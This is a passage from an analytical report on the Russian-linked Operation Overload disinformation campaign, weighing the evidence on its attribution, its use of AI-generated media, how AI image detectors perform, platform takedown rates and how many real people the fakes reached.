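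The entry lists New York University, Politico and the BBC among those the incident harmed, although the narration mentions none of them. They appear in The New York Times' article because of other false claims about USAID money that were circulating that week. The entry also lists synthetic audio technology among the "alleged" systems involved, so anyone who counts AI incidents from that field alone would include this one.

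### Other fakes from 2025

In another fake video that winter, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) supposedly welcomed the freeze on USAID grants. RSF (2025) found that Ucraniando, a pro-Russian Telegram channel with 29,000 subscribers, had helped to spread it. An hour after the channel posted the video, the Spanish-language edition of the Pravda network carried it and named the channel as its source. This tracing is more precise than any published for the E! News clip, and RSF could confirm first-hand that the statement was fake.

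The link to Operation Overload is much looser. RSF cites VIGINUM's research on Matryoshka as describing one of the campaigns against RSF. VIGINUM published that research in June 2024, before RSF had identified the first of at least six fake videos about itself, so the research can't show who made this one. Some of the six drew several hundred thousand views, and in August 2024 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, cited an invented RSF investigation from one of them at a press briefing. Her use of it shows that officials found the fake useful, but doesn't show that they ordered it.

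The attribution of the fakes that imitated ABC News, the BBC and Politico comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Politico's *Russia is quietly churning out fake content posing as US news* (2025) reported NewsGuard's findings that August, just after Politico itself became a target. Politico can say with authority that it never published a video, but it relies on NewsGuard to identify who did. The article uses Microsoft's name for the group, but that doesn't mean Microsoft examined these fakes. Politico also dates Microsoft's tracking to at least 2022, a year before the earliest fakes that CheckFirst attributes to the campaign, so Microsoft and CheckFirst may define the campaign slightly differently.

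NewsGuard was also the source for a BBC article, *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, which links the campaign to a video featuring a Dr Read. The company had spotted "common patterns" and thought the same network was probably responsible. The article also says the campaign is believed to have been behind a wave of synthetic videos against Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, during the country's 2025 election. It says that such posts are hard to trace, and that researchers connect them to organised groups through shared style and patterns of distribution. Distribution is usually the better evidence, because anyone can copy the look of a fake news report, but copying its distribution would require access to the same accounts or the same supplier of bots.

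## The June 2025 report on AI-made content, and how far that content reached

On 26 June 2025, four months after the USAID video spread, Atanasova and colleagues published *More Platforms, New Techniques, Powered by AI*, their third report on Operation Overload. They corrected it on 7 July. The researchers had collected nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, which used the identities of over 180 people and institutions. CheckFirst announced the report as evidence of an "AI fuelled escalation", but the evidence that AI caused the rise in output is much weaker than the evidence that output rose.

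### How much output grew

The first report, from June 2024, covered nine months and contained just over 250 fakes, or about 28 a month. The third covered ten months at most and contained nearly 600, or about 60 a month. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based group that studies disinformation, said in an advertisement for a webinar with the researchers that September that the campaign had hit "record numbers on all metrics".

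Better collection may explain part of the increase. By 2025 the researchers knew which channels and accounts to watch, and more newsrooms may have known where to forward a suspicious email. This especially affects the email count, because one heavily targeted contributor can raise the total a lot. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that analyses disinformation, alone received 339 of the campaign's emails, according to its report *AI-powered propaganda*. Some of the growth is still very likely real. The count of distinct fakes is more reliable, since a video sent to fifty newsrooms counts only once, and ISD, which gathered its own sample, also found the campaign expanding to more countries and a new platform in the second quarter of 2025.

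### How much of the material came from AI

CheckFirst describes the fakes as "often AI-generated or deceptively edited". This category includes both cloned voices and logos pasted on by hand, so CheckFirst gives no separate figure for AI. Debunk.org used forensic software and judged 34 percent of the content in the emails it received to be wholly or partly AI-generated, and more than half of the visual material to be either altered or AI-generated. Those figures cover only one organisation's inbox, and the operators may have sent other recipients different content.

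ISD estimated that roughly 40 percent of the campaign's videos on X in the first quarter of 2025 had AI-generated audio. That is close to Debunk.org's figure, although it measures something narrower. Together, the two figures suggest that the campaign used AI in a large minority of its output. The 2024 reports did not count AI use, so how fast that share rose is unknown. ISD's second-quarter study can't show the trend either, because its analysts used AI voiceovers as one sign that an account belonged to the campaign, which made them less likely to pick up accounts that posted only hand-made fakes.

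CheckFirst and Reset Tech also tied some of the still images to Flux, a text-to-image generator made by Black Forest Labs. Such evidence usually comes from image detectors, and its strength depends on how they work.

### What an image detector can show

An image detector is an AI model. Its developers train it on pictures they know came from cameras or from generators, until it can detect the statistical traces that generators leave. It then gives each new picture a score, often as a percentage. A score of 95 percent means that the picture closely resembles the generated ones from training. The share of pictures with that score that actually came from AI can differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on how common AI pictures are in the collection.

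Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 percent of real photographs. In a collection of 1,000 images, 100 of them from AI, it will flag 90 AI images and 45 photographs, so a third of its alarms are false. If 500 of the images are from AI, it will flag 450 of them and 25 photographs, so only about one alarm in twenty is false. An image from Operation Overload, which is known to use AI, is therefore more likely to be AI-made than a random news image with the same high score.

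Detectors also miss AI-made images. Indicator's *Briefing* describes a test in which Reuters cropped 40 images made with Meta AI to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta's own detector failed to identify 22 of them. People who paste pictures into fake headlines routinely crop them, and compression, which Telegram applies to images, can weaken detectors too. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a picture is genuine. High scores can also mislead people who trust them too much. According to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, some open-source investigators have used supposed AI detection to deny that authentic images are real.

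Identifying which generator made a picture is harder than detecting that AI made it. Detection software normally picks the closest match among the generators it was trained on, so it may attribute a picture from an unfamiliar model to a similar one. Several matches in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a detector tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pictures. Even a correct match to Flux would not show who used it. Anyone can download some versions of Flux and run them on their own computer, which leaves Black Forest Labs with no record of what they made.

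### Did AI cause the growth?

To show that AI caused the growth, researchers would need to know when the operators adopted each tool and whether AI-made fakes multiplied while hand-made ones stayed level, which totals for the whole period can't show. The operators also had other reasons to produce more, including elections in Germany, Poland and Moldova, and new platforms to post on. In its explanation, which is more modest than its headline, CheckFirst calls the increasing use of AI a sign that the operators were adapting to a wider set of available tools.

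Another cause, judging by ISD's figures, is that the fakes became simpler. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the share of posts on X that impersonated media organisations rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the share in English from 69 to 96 percent. Impersonations of individuals, such as academics and journalists, fell by 30 percentage points to 7 percent. ISD thinks the operators wanted to speed up production. A cloned academic needs a suitable recording and a matching script, whereas a fake Euronews report needs only a logo, some footage and a reusable synthetic narrator. So the campaign largely gave up its most elaborate use of AI while it was expanding, though it may have used just as much AI as before in a simpler form.

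Stronger evidence that AI raises output comes from a different Russian-backed operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site whose operators had adopted generative AI. The site was DCWeekly.org, which the BBC and Clemson University had exposed in December 2023, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The four researchers, including Darren Linvill, who traced the USAID video, studied nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change and found that output had doubled. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the articles were no less credible or persuasive than before.

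Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after it switched to AI, which nobody has done for Operation Overload. Their comparison could still mislead if the site's operators hired more staff or received more money at about the same time. It also covers written articles, which a language model can produce in seconds, while a fake news video still needs pictures and editing. The study makes AI a plausible cause of Operation Overload's growth, but it doesn't show how much of that growth came from AI.

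### Where the fakes went

The campaign still stored its material on Telegram and distributed it mainly from there. In 2024, Atanasova and colleagues traced the material on X to "a small cluster" of Russian-language channels. By mid-2025, according to ISD, they were describing hundreds of channels. The two descriptions may cover different things, since a channel can pass on fakes that started elsewhere. ISD excluded Telegram from its own study because posts there often seem to be for Russian speakers, so its conclusions about reach don't apply to that audience.

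On X, the operators paid what CheckFirst calls "hired amplification networks" to spread the posts. ISD distinguished two groups of bots by their timing. One group made all its reposts of an item within the same minute, while the other reposted it once a minute for hours, with no sudden spike.

The Bluesky accounts posed as members of the media. ISD detected no bots there, and the posts averaged less than one like. That average is probably the clearest measure of how much engagement the fakes drew without bot support, though Bluesky also removed most of them.

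The campaign reached TikTok in late May 2025. Between 26 May and 30 June, ISD found more than 60 accounts, over half of which claimed to belong to Euronews staff. Others used the names of Reuters, Politico and France 24. Many had what looked like professional headshots as profile pictures, which ISD thought were AI-generated. Generated faces are useful for fake accounts because an image search can't trace them to a real owner, the way it sometimes can a stolen photograph.

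One supposed Euronews journalist on TikTok collected nearly 300,000 views, while a supposed Reuters journalist got no engagement. CheckFirst calls the TikTok material "viral". ISD was more sceptical because some accounts had more likes than views, and one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. People normally see a video before they like it, so those likes almost certainly came from bots. That doesn't prove that bots also produced the nearly 300,000 views, and ISD gives no breakdown for the supposed Euronews journalist's account.

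### Did X remove the posts?

In its summary of the first report's 2024 findings, EU DisinfoLab wrote that X had "consistently failed" to curb the network. CheckFirst repeated the criticism in June 2025, saying that Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved but X still hosted clearly illegal content. It warned that X risked breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks such as election manipulation.

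Three weeks later, ISD reported that X had removed 73 percent of the posts in ISD's second-quarter sample, up from 20 percent in the first quarter. TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90 percent.

The dates explain much of the disagreement. CheckFirst began collecting in September 2024, so most of its data predates the improvement that ISD observed from April to June. That improvement did not come from X having more time to act. When ISD published its findings for each quarter, the second-quarter posts had been online for about two weeks to three and a half months, compared with five weeks to four months for the first-quarter posts.

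Part of the rise from 20 to 73 percent could come from how ISD collected its samples. The first-quarter sample missed posts that X deleted quickly. For the second quarter, ISD followed more than 200 X accounts, and it notes that most of the posts about Moldova disappeared "during the analysis period". Analysts who record posts sooner will see more of them disappear, even if the platform's behavior hasn't changed. The rise is probably too large for this to be the whole explanation.

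NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation* also found X improving. Its researchers bought fake engagement for non-political posts they had created, then watched how the platforms responded. X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, which the researchers considered a notable improvement. They ran the test in 2024, before ISD's low first-quarter figure, so X's progress may have been uneven.

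A high removal rate doesn't settle CheckFirst's legal complaint. ISD recorded whether posts had been removed, but not how long they had stayed up. The faster group of bots finishes its reposts within a minute, so a post deleted a week later would count as removed even though those reposts had already happened. ISD was also unsure why removals rose. X may have investigated the campaign, or the bots may have become so obvious that they set off automatic filters.

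### How many real people saw the fakes

ISD concluded that the campaign was failing both to engage real users and to avoid detection. More than a quarter of its posts from April to June were about Moldova, which was due to hold a parliamentary election in September 2025, and many accused President Maia Sandu of corruption or incompetence. The operators impersonated Euronews, the investigative group Bellingcat and the Orthodox Church. ISD found little sign that real users responded to these posts.

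However, ISD judged engagement mainly from posts that were still online, so it knew less about the audience of posts that platforms had already deleted. It might have missed a fake with a few thousand real viewers, though probably not one that spread as widely as the USAID video.

In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reached a similar view after comparing Operation Overload with other campaigns, including Russian and Chinese ones. Researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had predicted in January 2023 that generative AI would make influence operations both larger and more persuasive. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that campaigns had become faster and larger, but their quality had stayed low, with broken text, poor grammar and stiff synthetic presenters. This is compatible with the DCWeekly study, which found only that AI had not made the propaganda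 less convincing.

Their assessment of Operation Overload is not fully independent, since it draws on the work of ISD and CheckFirst. Any survey of exposed campaigns also has a selection problem, because analysts can only judge the fakes they catch, and the clumsy ones are easier to catch. Their assessment also raises the possibility that mass-produced falsehoods may end up in language models' training data, a harm that engagement figures would miss.

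The main reply to these low numbers is that the campaign needs very few successes. Oremus and Jiménez (2025), in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*, quote ISD's Joseph Bodnar as saying that if one video in a hundred gets traction, "that's a win that achieves its goal". Linvill told them that the operators "throw a lot of spaghetti at the wall". If one fake in 135 succeeds, as in ISD's first-quarter sample, a campaign that makes 28 a month can expect a hit about every five months, and one that makes 60 about every two. On this argument, AI helps simply by making each fake cheaper to produce.

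The arithmetic is shaky because one success is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Even if every fake had the same independent chance of success, one success in 135 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 25 to one in 5,000. The chance also varies between fakes. Musk was already posting a series of attacks on USAID when the E! News clip appeared, and it gave him something he wanted to share. Producing more fakes helps the operators mainly if it gives them more chances to match what someone like Musk wants to share, and hundreds of similar videos about Moldova may not do that.

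Nobody has confirmed that the clip's makers used AI, and much of its reach came from two large accounts. ISD (2025) nevertheless presented its success as illustrating the risks of AI-driven disinformation, which can be quick and cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that in other operations, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. Since AI had produced both, something else must have made the difference, most likely who posted and shared them.

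The campaign may care more about taking up fact-checkers' time than about getting views, but its success at that also seems to have been fading in at least one region. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* describes emails with claims as lurid as ever, including one that Ukrainian soldiers' bodies were being sent to Poland for their organs. But it reports that the effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe had "significantly diminished" because of greater awareness and better digital security. If fact-checkers recognise the emails and stop investigating each one, making more fakes does not take up more of their time.

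CheckFirst and ISD both worry about giving the operators publicity. CheckFirst asks journalists not to report on isolated fakes without explaining the wider campaign. ISD goes further, recommending coverage only when a fake attracts notable real engagement, the tactics change, or a large dataset reveals patterns that could help detect the campaign. ISD's advice is easier to defend for a campaign that tries to get its fakes debunked, but it depends on someone continuing to monitor the posts that get no coverage.

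### Activity in 2026

The campaign continued after these assessments, with the Olympic videos of February 2026, the hijacked Bluesky accounts that spring and the October posts about Macron and Merz. There are also signs that it was active around elections. In August ThreatCluster's *Overload*, an automated summary of threat reports, listed Matryoshka as targeting Germany's September elections with fake videos that accused candidates of serious crimes. The summary is weak evidence on its own, but the method it describes matches the campaign's fakes about German politicians in early 2025. The link to Hungary's election is weaker still, because ISD lists media coverage of "Russian information operations" there, a phrase that could refer to any of several campaigns.

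Bluesky deleted 8,526 accounts involved in state-linked influence operations in the year from May 2025, 4,907 of them since January 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Bluesky blocks 8,526 influence accounts over 1 year, targeting state-linked activity*. Bluesky said it usually removed an account within hours of its first post, after about 50 views on average. These are Bluesky's own figures, and they cover all state-linked operations, not just Operation Overload. They also don't show whether Bluesky was catching a larger share of the accounts or facing more of them.
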